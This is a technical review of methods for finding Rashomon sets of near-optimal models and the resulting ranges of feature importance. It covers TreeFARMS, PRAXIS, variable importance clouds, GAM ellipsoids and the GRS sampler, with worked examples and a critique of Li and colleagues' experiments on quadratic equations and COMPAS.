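The search depends on bounds that show when a partial tree can't lead to a valid one. Suppose the limit on a tree's score is 0.21 and each leaf adds 0.01. A partial tree has three leaves. Two are finished and together misclassify 16% of all rows, and the third may still split. In the best case, the third leaf leads to no errors, so the score is at least 0.16 + 0.03 = 0.19. This is below the limit, so the search keeps the partial tree.

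A second bound uses rows with identical features but different labels. No split can separate such rows, so any tree must misclassify some of them. If the unfinished leaf contains enough of them to guarantee errors on another 3% of all rows, the best possible score rises to 0.22. TreeFARMS then discards the partial tree and every tree that could grow from it. A third bound accounts for the leaf that another split would add. If the best possible score is 0.205, one more leaf would raise it to 0.215, so there is no point in splitting further.

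GOSDT uses similar bounds, but it can discard anything worse than the best tree found so far. Xin and colleagues replaced that changing threshold with the fixed Rashomon limit and switched off two other bounds that could have removed near-optimal trees.

Storing the results is the other difficulty. Because the training error is a count of rows, many subtrees have exactly the same score, and TreeFARMS stores them as a group. If a split has 1,000 possible left branches with one score and 1,000 possible right branches with another, a single link between the two groups represents a million trees.

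On Monk2, a small artificial dataset, TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a Bayesian method that samples trees found 488 distinct ones, and three other methods, which trained trees on many subsets of the data, found around 20,000 each. Most trees from all four methods were outside the Rashomon set. Xin and colleagues point out that without a complete list of the set, nobody could have known how little of it these methods reach.

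A complete list also gives the exact range of each feature's importance for the class. In a survey about whether drivers would accept a coupon for a bar, two features describing how often people already went to bars had both the highest minimum and the highest maximum importance, so every good tree relied on them. When the list is too long to go through, Xin and colleagues estimate the ranges from a uniform random sample. They found that about a quarter of the trees was usually enough, which is still a lot of trees when the set is very large.

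TreeFARMS fails the requirement to accept any reference model, but it is more flexible about the loss than one might expect. Balanced accuracy, for instance, gives the error rates in the two classes equal weight. Suppose 70% of the rows are positive and the analyst wants every tree with a balanced score (balanced error plus the leaf penalty) of up to 0.25. Xin and colleagues prove that all of these trees have an ordinary score of at most

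2 × 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.35

so TreeFARMS can list the trees up to 0.35 and rescore them. They prove a similar result for the F1-score, another metric for unbalanced data. The first list has to be generous, though. In this example, a tree that says "yes" to everyone has an error rate of only 0.30, so the list would include plenty of trees that have learned almost nothing.

### A faster search that can miss trees

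TreeFARMS discards a split only if it would exceed the limit even with perfect predictions in the unfinished branches. PRAXIS, the approximate method of Heile and colleagues, uses a stricter test. It completes both branches of each possible split with a fast tree-building algorithm and drops the split if the completed branches together exceed the limit.

Suppose the limit is 100, counting errors and leaf penalties together, and the quick completions of one split score 40 on the left and 50 on the right. PRAXIS keeps the split and searches for left branches that score up to 50, since the right branch accounts for the other 50. If it later finds a right branch that scores 46, the limit on the left rises to 54 and PRAXIS searches that side again.

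Suppose the quick completions of another split score 55 and 48, for a total of 103. PRAXIS drops the split, even if a slower search would have found a left branch scoring 50, which would give a valid tree with a total of 98. Every tree PRAXIS returns is valid, but PRAXIS can miss valid trees when the quick algorithm does poorly.

Heile and colleagues measured time and peak memory for trees up to depth 5, with a leaf penalty of 0.02 and a tolerance of 3%. SORTeD is the exact method that lists trees from best to worst.

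| Dataset | Rows | Features | PRAXIS | SORTeD | TreeFARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 s, 130 MB | 7.2 s, 164 MB | 65 s, 3,742 MB |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.79 s, 292 MB | 683 s, 1,068 MB | 553 s, 28,336 MB |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 s, 279 MB | 34 hours, 22,013 MB | Did not finish |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 min, 21,538 MB | Did not finish | Did not finish |

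"Did not finish" means the method needed more than 90 hours or 200 GB. The memory figures include loading the software and data, so they understate PRAXIS's memory savings on small datasets.

PRAXIS was also tested for recall, the share of the true Rashomon set that it finds, on 22 datasets with two leaf penalties. The lowest average was 0.984, and on most datasets PRAXIS found every tree. Recall can be measured only where an exact method finishes, so there is no figure for Higgs.

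Heile and colleagues conclude that results based on these sets are unlikely to change. I expect that to hold for averages, but a range of importance depends on its two most extreme trees, and a recall of 0.984 doesn't show which trees are missing. A poor quick completion is more likely to exclude a tree close to the limit than one well below it, so the missing trees are probably close to the limit, where the extremes of importance are also likely to be.

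Heile and colleagues put the number of trees of depth 4 on 20 features at about 8.4 × 10¹⁸. This matches the direct count given earlier and is smaller than the figure usually quoted for only 10 features, which is further evidence that the usual figure is wrong.

### The ellipsoid behind the variable importance cloud

Linear regression requires no search. The squared error is quadratic in the coefficients, so the models within the tolerance fill an ellipsoid. In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2019) start from this ellipsoid and compute each feature's importance for every model in it. They call the resulting set of scores the variable importance cloud.

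If the features are independent and have mean 0, the cloud is also an ellipsoid. For ordinary least squares, the range for a feature x is

2·Cov(x, y)² ÷ Var(x) ± 2·|Cov(x, y)|·√(ε·L ÷ Var(x))

where L is the loss of the best model and ε is the proportional tolerance. In the earlier example with y = 2·x1 + x2 plus noise, the covariance of x1 and y is 2, the loss is 1 and the tolerance is 0.1. The formula gives 8 ± 1.26, the same range that GRS finds by rescaling x1.

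With correlated features, the cloud has a curved shape, and Dong and Rudin approximate it with an ellipsoid by treating importance as a straight-line function of the coefficients near the best model. Here are the results when x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9:

| Method | Importance of x1 |
|---|---|
| Rescaling x1 alone | 6.74–9.26 |
| Ellipsoid approximation of the cloud | 2.63–13.37 |
| Exact cloud | 3.53–14.27 |

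The approximation has the right width but is 0.9 too low at both ends. It is still far better than the one-feature search, because the ellipsoid covers models that rely more on one feature and less on the other.

The analyst could not have detected the shift from Dong and Rudin's printed formula for the approximation error, which gives zero at both ends of this range. The formula multiplies the covariance of two features by the change in one coefficient and by the sum of the changes in both coefficients, and at each end these changes are equal and opposite. The correct second-order term is twice the covariance times the product of the two changes, which gives an error of 0.9.

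Logistic regression has no exact formula, so Dong and Rudin estimate the ellipsoid by sampling:

1. Find the best logistic model.
2. Draw 500 sets of coefficients from a box around it and discard the invalid ones.
3. Fit an ellipsoid to the rest with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most.
4. Enlarge the ellipsoid slightly, draw 500 more sets from it and discard the invalid ones.
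5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the shape is stable.

They choose the box so that about 75% of the first draws survive. If every draw survived, the box would be too small to reach the edge of the Rashomon set, so the sampler deliberately produces some invalid models to find that edge. This may be why VIC gets a "no" for search efficiency, though elsewhere in the preprint Li and colleagues say the ellipsoid saves time by letting the search work outwards from the centre. But GRS also has to try invalid models to find the limit, and it gets a "yes".

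To get more draws near the edge, Dong and Rudin sample the distance from the centre using a Beta(1, 1) distribution, but this probably has the opposite effect. Beta(1, 1) is uniform, so it places 10% of the draws in the outermost tenth of the radius. With six coefficients, drawing uniformly from the whole volume would place 47% of them there.

They also apply the idea to decision trees, and avoid duplicates by treating a tree as a list of predictions, one for each combination of yes-or-no feature values. Two trees that split in a different order but always agree therefore count as one. The best tree predicts the majority label for each combination. Flipping a prediction adds as many errors as the difference between the two labels' counts for that combination, so the search flips the predictions with the smallest differences first.

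For example, suppose the best tree makes 100 errors, the tolerance allows 10 more, and the four smallest gaps are 3, 5, 6 and 20. The valid options are to flip nothing, any one of the first three, 3 and 5 together, or 3 and 6 together. Flipping 5 and 6 would add 11 errors. This gives six valid prediction rules, and the search can stop without looking at any others.

Dong and Rudin also study an image classifier, so the preprint's entries for VIC, "logistic classifier" and "classification", are too narrow. But the method for finding the Rashomon set differs for each model class, so a user with another kind of black-box model would have to devise a new method. VIC therefore doesn't meet the requirement to accept any reference model.

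The cloud keeps all of a model's importance scores together, and Dong and Rudin plot them for two features at a time. A downward slope means that good models can rely less on one feature if they rely more on the other.

### Ellipsoids for additive models

A generalised additive model adds up one curve per feature. A model of loan default might add a curve for age to a curve for income, and an analyst can plot each curve to see exactly what the model does. The curves are usually step functions with one coefficient for each interval of the feature, and sparse models have few steps.

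Zhong, Chen and colleagues, in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, look for the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the Rashomon set of these models. They first fix the set of steps, which makes the problem a form of logistic regression. The curvature of the loss at the best model gives a first ellipsoid. They then use gradient descent to enlarge and reshape it, with a heavy penalty when a model drawn from the ellipsoid exceeds the loss limit.

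Different models may have steps in different places, and repeating the whole calculation for each arrangement would take too long. Zhong and colleagues instead derive the approximations from one large ellipsoid. Removing a step forces two neighbouring coefficients to be equal, which is equivalent to cutting the ellipsoid with a flat plane. The cut is a smaller ellipsoid that they can calculate directly. For example, if 10 features have 30 intervals in total, neighbouring intervals could merge in 20 places. There are 15,504 ways to reduce the total to 25 intervals, and the large ellipsoid supplies an approximation for each of them (some of the cuts may be empty).

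The output is an ellipsoid rather than a list of models. An analyst can draw as many models from it as needed, and nearly all of them should be valid if the fit is good, so the SER of these later draws is close to 1. Zhong and colleagues find a feature's range of importance without drawing models, by solving an optimisation problem for the lowest and highest importance within the ellipsoid. Their importance score is the average size of a feature's coefficients, weighted by how many rows fall in each interval, so the ranges aren't comparable with those from permutation importance.

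Because the ellipsoid sits inside the Rashomon set, the importance ranges it gives tend to be too narrow, even when it fills most of the set's volume. For example, a circle inscribed in a square covers 79% of the area but reaches only 71% of the way from the centre to a corner. The Rashomon set is rounder than a square, especially at small tolerances, where the loss is nearly quadratic, but the extremes of importance are on its boundary, where the ellipsoid is least accurate.

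### Counting and sampling rule sets

A rule set predicts "yes" if at least one of its rules applies. With M candidate rules there are 2ᴹ − 1 possible rule sets, so 50 candidates give about 10¹⁵. Ciaperoni and colleagues score each rule set by its errors plus a penalty for every rule in it, and offer an exhaustive search and two sampling methods.

The exhaustive search adds rules one at a time and stops when the false positives and the penalties exceed the limit. This is safe because another rule can only add "yes" predictions, so it cannot remove a false positive.

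One of their other bounds, as printed, is not safe. It discards a rule set if the number of rules is greater than

(limit − false positives − penalties so far) ÷ penalty per rule

which counts the penalties twice. Suppose the limit is 0.25, each rule costs 0.05, and a set of three rules has no false positives but misses positive cases amounting to 5% of the rows. Its score is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, so it is valid. But the formula gives (0.25 − 0 − 0.15) ÷ 0.05 = 2, and three rules is more than two, so the search would discard it. If the code follows the printed version, the list isn't complete. Leaving the "penalties so far" out of the formula corrects it.

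The first sampling method divides all possible rule sets into random cells and lists the valid ones in a single cell. This also gives an estimate of the total. If one of 1,024 equal cells contains 37 valid rule sets, the Rashomon set probably contains around 38,000. The second method visits random parts of the search space and builds its sample as it goes, which is faster but usually less accurate.

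Ciaperoni and colleagues want every valid rule set to have nearly the same chance of selection. If the Rashomon set has N members, they require

1 ÷ ((1 + κ)·N) ≤ chance of selecting a given rule set ≤ (1 + κ) ÷ N

where κ is a small number that the user chooses. With N = 1,000 and κ = 0.2, each rule set would have a chance of between 0.083% and 0.12%.

This aim differs from implementation sparsity. A nearly uniform sample shows what is typical of the Rashomon set and can be used to estimate how rare a kind of model is, but it isn't designed to find extremes. If one valid rule set in a thousand makes little use of prior offences, a uniform sample of 1,000 will miss all such rule sets about 37% of the time. A uniform sample also keeps duplicates, which count towards its estimates.

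### Sampling neural networks

Nobody can list all the good neural networks for a problem, and their Rashomon set has no convenient shape. The simplest way to sample it is to train the same architecture many times from random initial weights and keep the networks within the limit. This works with any loss the training procedure can handle. A black-box reference can set the limit, but the sampler doesn't search around it. Each attempt requires a full training run, and most of the networks trained this way in the preprint's experiments were invalid.

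Random starts don't guarantee different explanations either. In the example with two copies of the same feature, the model w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2 is equally good for every w. Suppose gradient descent starts with both coefficients at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. Because the copies are identical, every step changes both coefficients by the same amount, so their difference never changes. Training ends when they add up to 1, so w is always between 0.45 and 0.55. The importance of x1 then runs from 0.41 to 0.61, when the true range is 0 to 2. More training runs wouldn't help, because the training procedure keeps the models close together.

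Adversarial weight perturbation starts from one trained network and shifts its weights in a chosen direction until the loss reaches the limit, usually to change a particular person's prediction as much as possible. It needs access to the weights, so it can't be used on a black-box model, but it avoids retraining and its models stay near the loss limit by design.

The results depend heavily on which people it targets. In the linear example with a correlation of 0.9, the prediction for a person with x1 = 1 and x2 = −1 changes most when the coefficient of x1 rises and that of x2 falls, or the reverse. Pushing this prediction as far as the tolerance allows in each direction gives two models, in which the importance of x1 is 14.27 and 3.53, the ends of the true range.

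For a person with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, the prediction changes most when both coefficients move together, but the importance of x1 then ranges only from 7.89 to 8.02. With a correlation of 0.9, most people resemble this person more than the first, so a sampler that targets typical people would find almost no disagreement. Li and colleagues suspect that both weight perturbation and random starts can get stuck in part of the range. Targeting unusual combinations of features, or varying the importance score directly, would make sense for exploring attributions rather than predictions.

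Dropout can produce varied models with less computation. During training, it switches off random units of a network so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. If it stays on after training, every random draw gives a slightly different network, and the only extra computation is making the predictions again. A gentler version multiplies each weight by a random number close to 1.

In the linear example with independent features, switching off x1 would raise the loss by 4, far above the tolerance of 0.1. With the gentler version, random multipliers with a standard deviation of 0.14 raise the loss by 0.1 on average, and about two-thirds of the draws are valid. In a linear model this is the same as putting a random mask on the inputs, so, like GRS, it cannot change a coefficient of zero, but it does change several features at once. In a network with hidden layers, dropout can also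 change how the features combine, which a mask on the inputs cannot do.

All three methods work only on models that the user can modify internally or retrain. None checks for duplicates, so an analyst would have to compare the attributions afterwards and remove any repeats from the sample.

### What a complete set can still answer

People who build exhaustive methods reasonably object to small samples because analysts often don't know in advance what they will want from a model. Heile and colleagues note that once the whole set is available, finding the fairest model, or one that obeys some constraint, takes only a loop through the list. Zhong and colleagues make a similar point about domain experts, who often can't state all their requirements until they see a model that violates one. With their ellipsoid, a user can redraw a curve by hand and get the nearest model that is still within the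 tolerance.

A sample chosen for its range of attributions can't promise any of this. Among the rule sets that Ciaperoni and colleagues found for COMPAS, one predicts reoffending for anyone with more than three prior crimes or aged 18 to 25. Its accuracy is 0.65, and it scores 0.19 on a measure of how differently it treats racial groups. Another replaces the age condition with being male and having one to three prior crimes. Its accuracy is 0.62 and its score on race is 0.09. Someone concerned about race would want to see the second one, but nothing about sampling for attributions ensures that it appears. (It also uses gender explicitly, so it may do worse on that.)

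Functional sparsity can require a sampler to remove a model that matters. Suppose a lender looks at two independent yes-or-no features, each true for half of the applicants. Applicants with both features always repay, those with neither never do, and those with exactly one repay half the time. One tree approves only applicants with both features, while another approves applicants with at least one.

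| | Requires both | Requires at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 25% | 25% |
| Importance of each feature | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 |
| Applicants approved | 25% | 75% |

The two trees are equally accurate, and no model can do better. Their attributions are identical for both features and for the pair, so they are functionally redundant and Li and colleagues would keep only one of them. Yet their predictions differ for half of all applicants, so the choice of tree affects who gets a loan.

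An analyst can also use a complete set to answer questions about the data. Suppose the best tree has a score of 0.20, and the analyst later learns that 1% of the records may be wrong. Xin and colleagues prove that if the original tolerance was at least 10%, the best tree without those records is already in the set. The analyst can then rescore the set instead of starting again.

None of this helps an analyst with a neural network, and even for trees the list can be too long to use. At a million trees a second, looping once through the 10¹² trees that Xin and colleagues report for one COMPAS setting would take more than 11 days. If the list is short enough, the analyst can keep all of it and prune it only for the report. A complete list is easy to prune for attributions, but a sampler that returned only the pruned models would have to search again for each new question.

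## What the comparison experiments found

Li and colleagues tested GRS in two experiments. The first used an artificial problem with a known formula, so they could calculate the correct attributions and check whether the sampled ranges contained them. In the second, they ran GRS and four other samplers on public datasets, where nobody knows the correct attributions, and compared how wide a range each one found.

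### Solving quadratic equations

In the artificial task, a model receives the coefficients a, b and c of ax² + bx + c = 0 and predicts the two roots. Li and colleagues drew 12,000 equations, with a distributed uniformly between 0.01 and 1, and b and c between −1 and 1. They used 80% for training and 10% each for testing and validation.

They trained three models: an ordinary neural network, a random forest, and a physics-informed neural network, which learns from the equation itself instead of from solved examples. Each model in turn served as the reference for GRS, with a tolerance of 10%. To find the correct attributions, they applied permutation importance to the exact formula and averaged 100 repetitions:

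| Feature or pair | Correct attribution | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| a | 17.61 | 0.15 |
| b | 13.52 | 0.20 |
| c | 0.84 | 0.004 |
| Interaction of a and b | −11.04 | 0.30 |
| Interaction of a and c | −0.22 | 0.12 |
| Interaction of b and c | −0.18 | 0.30 |

The interaction of a and b is negative because shuffling both raises the loss by only 20.09, much less than the sum of their separate effects. Shuffling either one already makes the prediction poor, so shuffling the other as well adds less loss than shuffling it alone would.

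These values depend heavily on the lower limit for a. When a is small, one root is large, at roughly −b/a, and the sign of b determines which of the two outputs it is. If k is the lowest allowed value of a, and we ignore everything except the large root, the importance scores are approximately

importance of a ≈ ⅓ × [ 1/k − (ln(1/k) ÷ (1 − k))² ]

importance of b ≈ 5 ÷ (24k)

| Lowest value of a | Importance of a | Importance of b | Interaction |
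|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 57 | 42 | −36 |
| 0.01 | 26 | 21 | −16 |
| 0.02 | 11 | 10 | −7 |

The published values are about two-thirds of those in the middle row, in nearly the same proportions. The particular equations drawn could explain the shortfall. Half of the average of 1/a², which largely determines these scores, comes from the 1% of equations with a below 0.02, and a test set of 1,200 would have only about 12 of those. More than a third of the equations have complex roots, and how these are treated could also matter. Li and colleagues mention that the outputs may be complex but don't explain how the models or the loss handle them.

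According to a footnote, the limit was set at 0.01 instead of 0 to speed up training, and this has no impact on the conclusion. But doubling the limit would roughly halve the "ground truth", and with no limit the scores for a and b would be infinite. Permutation importance always depends on the data, so this isn't an error, but 17.61 describes the quadratic formula only for this choice of inputs.

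### What it means for a range to contain the truth

Li and colleagues report that the sampled ranges "encompass the ground truth value" and conclude that using a Rashomon set reduces dependence on the reference model.

The full Rashomon set would always pass this test if the model class included the exact formula. The formula has zero loss, so it would belong to the set, and the range would include its attributions. The experiment therefore tests whether the sampler, GRS, can reach the correct attributions using only rescaled versions of the reference model.

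The answer means little unless we know how wide the range is. The random forest had an R² of 0.98, so it left 2% of the variation unexplained, and a tolerance of 10% lets the loss rise by another 0.2% of the variation. If the forest's errors are unrelated to its predictions, then under the same approximation as before, rescaling a or b alone could change the large predictions and the importance of a by about 4%. The importance would then range from 16.9 to 18.4 around the correct value.

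If the range is that narrow and contains 17.61, the forest's own score was already within about 4% of the true value, and an analyst would have lost little by reporting only that model. If the range is much wider, it is less impressive that it contains the true value. The result would be most valuable if the reference score were clearly wrong and the range still included the true value without being very wide. Checking this requires the reference score and both ends of the range, which the preprint shows only in plots.

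A weak reference also makes the test easier to pass in one respect, because the range around its score is wider. The tolerance is a fraction of the reference's loss, so a model with four times the loss gets a range about twice as wide, though its own score may be further from the truth. This matters for the claim in the 2026 abstract that attributions align with the ground truth even when the reference is sub-optimal.

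Random shuffling can also widen the ranges. Single measurements for *a* vary by about 1.5, so twenty measurements of the same unchanged model would typically span 5.6, nearly four times the width of the range just calculated. Averaging ten shuffles per model would reduce that span to 1.8, still slightly wider than that range.

For b and c, the correct interaction is smaller than its standard error, so a range that contains −0.18 can't show that the sampler detected anything.

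The experiment better supports the simpler claim that GRS can run on different kinds of reference model. GRS ran on two neural networks trained in different ways and on a forest, and the user didn't need a separate search method for each.

### Five samplers on real data

Li and colleagues used six datasets in the second experiment: COMPAS, FICO credit risk, breast cancer, and three on whether drivers would accept coupons for bars, coffee houses or expensive restaurants. The text gives the total as five, but the figures show all six. Each dataset has between 10 and 16 yes-or-no features. The tolerances were 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 15%.

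The experiments compared GRS with TreeFARMS, the variable importance cloud (VIC), random starts and adversarial weight perturbation. For the comparison, 200 networks were trained from random starts and 1,000 logistic models were drawn for VIC, and only the valid models were kept. Every model was evaluated with the same log-loss on the same test set, and the lowest loss of any trained model set the limit for all five methods. Sharing the loss and the test data was a sound choice because FER depends on both.

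On COMPAS, the main results were:

| Sampler | Models | FER for single features | FER for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeFARMS | Over 20,000 at a tolerance of 10% | Widest | Narrower than GRS |
| GRS | Fewer than VIC | Second widest | Widest |
| VIC | More than GRS | Did not grow with the tolerance | Did not grow with the tolerance |
| Random starts | Fewer valid models than weight perturbation | Similar to weight perturbation | Similar to weight perturbation |

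VIC found no valid models on the breast cancer and FICO data at a tolerance of 1%. This shows that logistic regression fitted those datasets less well, but it is weak evidence about how VIC searches.

Li and colleagues conclude that FER does not increase with the number of models. This can only be true across samplers, since adding a model to a given sample never lowers its FER. Even across samplers, TreeFARMS is an exception. It had by far the most models and the widest range for single features, and Li and colleagues attribute that range to the number of trees. A better interpretation is that the number of models matters less than where the sampler searches for them.

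VIC's results fit this reading. In a logistic model, the range of importance should grow roughly in proportion to the square root of the tolerance, becoming nearly four times as wide as the tolerance rises from 1% to 15%. A flat FER suggests the draws came from too small a region. This would happen if, for example, Li and colleagues drew the 1,000 models once for a small tolerance and then filtered the same models at each larger tolerance. Dong and Rudin's method fits a new ellipsoid for each tolerance, which should give wider ranges as the tolerance grows.

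Li and colleagues title one part of their discussion "Most models are redundant in terms of attributions". Their evidence is that larger samples often had no wider FER, but a new model can have a different explanation without extending any range. The Chebyshev distance, which they define earlier in the preprint, would test redundancy directly, but they do not report it for any of the samples.

### Differences in search or differences in models

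The comparison varies both the search method and the kind of model. TreeFARMS searches among sparse trees, VIC searches among logistic models, and the other methods start from neural networks. If one method finds a wider range, either difference could be the reason.

This is especially relevant to pairs of features, where GRS came first. A tree with five leaves has four splits, so it uses at most four of the 12 COMPAS features, and at most six of the 66 pairs can have a nonzero interaction. A neural network usually uses every feature, so all 66 interactions can vary when GRS rescales the network's inputs. Different trees use different pairs, so a large set of trees can still have a wide range of interactions for each pair, but the network gives GRS an advantage unrelated to its search.

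GRS accepts any reference model, so Li and colleagues could have separated the two effects. They could have compared GRS with TreeFARMS when starting from the best sparse tree, and with VIC when starting from the best logistic model. The first test would be difficult for GRS because rescaling a yes-or-no feature either leaves a tree's split unchanged or disables it. In *CASHomon Sets*, feature importance differs between model classes, which is independent evidence that the type of model matters.

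The shared log-loss also favours networks and logistic models over TreeFARMS, because they are trained on it or a similar loss. Li and colleagues describe the TreeFARMS reference on the breast cancer data as poorly trained, but it is the best tree by TreeFARMS's own score. A high log-loss may only mean that the tree was optimised for a different objective.

Overlapping features probably affected all six datasets. In the FICO data, three features record whether the same external risk estimate is below 0.49, 0.65 or 0.80. In the bar data, four features divide the number of bar visits into separate bands, so only one can be true for any driver. The appendix also lists one feature twice for the breast cancer data and another twice for FICO. These repetitions are probably typing errors, but if not, each of the two datasets contains a duplicate feature.

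If GRS moves such features one at a time, it misses models that rely less on one and more on another. TreeFARMS includes trees that split on one age limit and trees that split on a neighbouring one. This may partly explain why TreeFARMS found wider ranges for single features.

### Agreement with domain knowledge

On COMPAS, Li and colleagues found similar trends across the samplers. They say the results consistently link having no juvenile felonies or misdemeanours to a lower likelihood of reoffending, and having more than three prior offences to a higher one.

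Both statements are plausible, but permutation importance can't establish either because it doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect. A feature that makes reoffending more likely can have the same score as one that makes it less likely. The samplers may give consistent evidence that these features matter, but the direction has to come from another source, such as the model's predictions or the raw data.

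The same applies to the findings on pairs. For example, Li and colleagues report that defendants under 23 with no juvenile crimes have a higher risk, but an interaction score doesn't identify which combination of values has the higher risk.

The samplers gave partly different results. With VIC, gender was more important than age, whereas random starts and weight perturbation gave the two similar importance and covered only part of the range for each. An analyst who used only one sampler could therefore have reported a ranking that another would not support. Li and colleagues recommend examining the valid models from all the methods together, but leave this for further work.

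### A hundred times fewer models

Li and colleagues claim more for GRS in the abstract of their 2026 paper, reporting comparable or higher FER with up to about 100 times fewer models than "exhaustive baselines such as TreeFARMS". The experiments cover the quadratic task and five real datasets. The abstract does not specify the dataset or tolerance behind the 100-fold figure, or whether the FER is for single features, pairs or both.

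The preprint illustrates the scale with an example: if TreeFARMS returns 20,000 trees, a sample 100 times smaller has 200 models. But the ratio depends strongly on the settings. A one-feature search with four levels of loss returns 97 models, about 206 times fewer than 20,000. Recording only the two ends for each feature would return 25 models, or 800 times fewer, with the same first-order FER if the extremes lie at those ends. Raising the tolerance would increase the number of trees and so increase the ratio.

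Pruning could also shrink the TreeFARMS list by more than 100 times. For COMPAS, keeping only the trees with the highest and lowest attributions would leave at most 156 trees instead of 20,000, with no loss of FER. The factor of 100 therefore mostly reflects how repetitive the full list is. GRS has the advantage of not producing that list, but the value of this advantage depends on the time saved, which a count of models doesn't measure.

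Li and colleagues say in the preprint that they left some models out of the plots because of the computation required, and that considering all the COMPAS trees is impractical. If they also left trees out when calculating FER, the true range for TreeFARMS could be wider than they report.

For this dataset, scoring every tree should be easy. Twelve yes-or-no features have 4,096 combinations, including impossible ones that shuffling can create. A tree assigns a prediction to each combination, so its average loss after shuffling is a weighted average of its losses on them. The weights depend on the data and are the same for every tree, so an analyst could calculate them once for the original data, the 12 features and the 66 pairs, then apply them to all the trees. For 20,000 trees and two possible outcomes, this takes about 13 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. The results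 would be exact, with no variation from random shuffling.

Newer tree methods have also changed what a fair baseline would be. Li and colleagues object that TreeFARMS doesn't let users control the number of models, but Arslan and colleagues removed that limitation with SORTeD, and Heile and colleagues developed PRAXIS, which approximates the whole set with much less computation. Comparing GRS with 200 trees from SORTeD, or with a pruned list from PRAXIS, would be a harder test than counting everything TreeFARMS returns.

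### Evidence from other groups

No independent group appears to have published a replication of these experiments. This gap is significant because Li and colleagues designed the sampler, the two requirements and the measures. GRS pushes each feature to the loss limit, which is a direct way to increase FER. Random starts and weight perturbation have other purposes, so a comparison based on FER favours GRS.

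*CASHomon Sets* reviews earlier samplers for linear models, trees, rule sets, neural networks and several other model classes, but not GRS, so this related work doesn't fill the gap. The paper's own algorithm, TruVaRImp, predicts the loss of untried model settings, with a margin of uncertainty for each prediction. Once a setting's whole margin lies on one side of the loss limit, the algorithm classifies the setting as valid or invalid without training the model. It estimates the limit at the same time, because the limit depends on the best model's loss, which is unknown at the start.

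On nine datasets, TruVaRImp identified valid models as well as or better than several alternatives, including simple random sampling. This is a different measure from an FER, so the two can't be compared. The result does suggest that predicting, before training, which models are likely to fail could reduce the waste that SER measures.

*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) provides independent evidence about the risk of searching around a single network. It found that methods that depend on one pre-trained network performed worse than retraining. The paper measured disagreement between predictions, so its result may not fully apply to attributions. Still, it fits the COMPAS comparison, in which random starts produced fewer valid networks than weight perturbation but a similar FER. The paper suggests retraining a few networks and then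 exploring around each, much as an analyst could start GRS from several reference models.

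## How common attribution methods behave across near-optimal models

Li and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2024 preprint that generalisability and implementation sparsity are "not satisfied by most known attribution methods". They presumably meant methods for exploring Rashomon sets, since they make the same complaint about those in their introduction. Taken literally, the claim is about methods such as SHAP and LIME, which score the features of a given model, but Li and colleagues do not test that claim. The five methods in their summary table are all samplers, and they score features by permutation importance in their experiments.

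The wording probably comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the 2017 paper by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan that introduced integrated gradients. Its abstract has an almost identical sentence, but the two axioms there are about attribution methods, and one of them is called implementation invariance.

An attribution method takes one model and returns scores, while a sampler selects the models to be scored. Some of the requirements therefore don't apply to attribution methods. For example, SHAP has no search efficiency ratio because it doesn't search for models. But it is still reasonable to ask whether an attribution method works on any type of model, can use any loss, can score interactions, and gives different scores to models that work differently.

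### Five methods and two copied features

Permutation importance scores a feature for a whole dataset. Four other common methods explain one prediction at a time:

- SHAP treats the prediction as a payoff that the features share, and gives each feature its average contribution over all the combinations of other features it could join.
- LIME creates artificial rows near the row in question, collects the model's predictions for them and fits a simple linear model, whose coefficients are the scores.
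- Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a baseline input, often all zeros, to the row. It averages the slope of the prediction along the way and multiplies it by the distance each feature has moved.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a neural network's output and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among its inputs according to their contributions.

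In the copied-feature example, every model w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2 predicts 1 for a row where x1 and x2 are both 1. SHAP in its usual form gives x1 a score of w and x2 a score of 1 − w. Three of the other four methods give the same scores if LIME fits plain slopes, integrated gradients uses a baseline of zero and the model is a single layer. Across the Rashomon set, the score of x1 therefore ranges from 0 to 1, while its permutation importance ranges from 0 to 2. All five methods show the disagreement, but on different scales, so FERs from different methods can't be compared.

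The SHAP range depends on how the method fills in features missing from a combination. The usual form uses values from other rows, which creates the same impossible rows as shuffling. Another form uses only values that fit the features still present. Either copy alone is then enough to predict 1, so the two split the credit at 0.5 each, whatever w is. Across the same models, the range for x1 shrinks from 0–1 to the single value 0.5.

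| Method | Works on | Uses the loss | Scores pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Any model | Yes, any loss | Yes |
| SHAP | Any model | Not normally | With an extension |
| LIME | Any model | Not normally | If the analyst adds product terms |
| Integrated gradients | Models with useful slopes | Not normally | With an extension |
| LRP | Neural networks | Not normally | With an extension |

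A decision tree's prediction is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and integrated gradients would give every feature a score of zero. LRP needs access to a network's layers, so it can't be used on the black-box reference models that GRS accepts.

Scores for pairs of features matter for these methods too, because single-feature scores can hide interactions. If x1 and x2 are independent with mean 0, the models ½x1 + ½x2 and x1·x2 both predict 1 for a row where both features are 1. SHAP and integrated gradients give each feature 0.5 in both models, so you can't tell from that row's single-feature scores that the second model multiplies its inputs.

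### What the loss adds

Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that SHAP values depend only on the model's predictions, not on the true outcome. If a model relies on a useless feature, SHAP will therefore give that feature a high score. SAGE, a related method, divides the model's performance, rather than its prediction, among the features.

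Loss-based methods can still assign importance to a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. In one of Ewald and colleagues' examples, the outcome is pure noise with variance 1, x2 is a copy of x1, and the model is x1 − x2. The model predicts zero for every row of the original data, which is the best possible prediction, and its mean squared error is 1. Shuffling x1 raises the error to 3, so x1 has an importance of 2.

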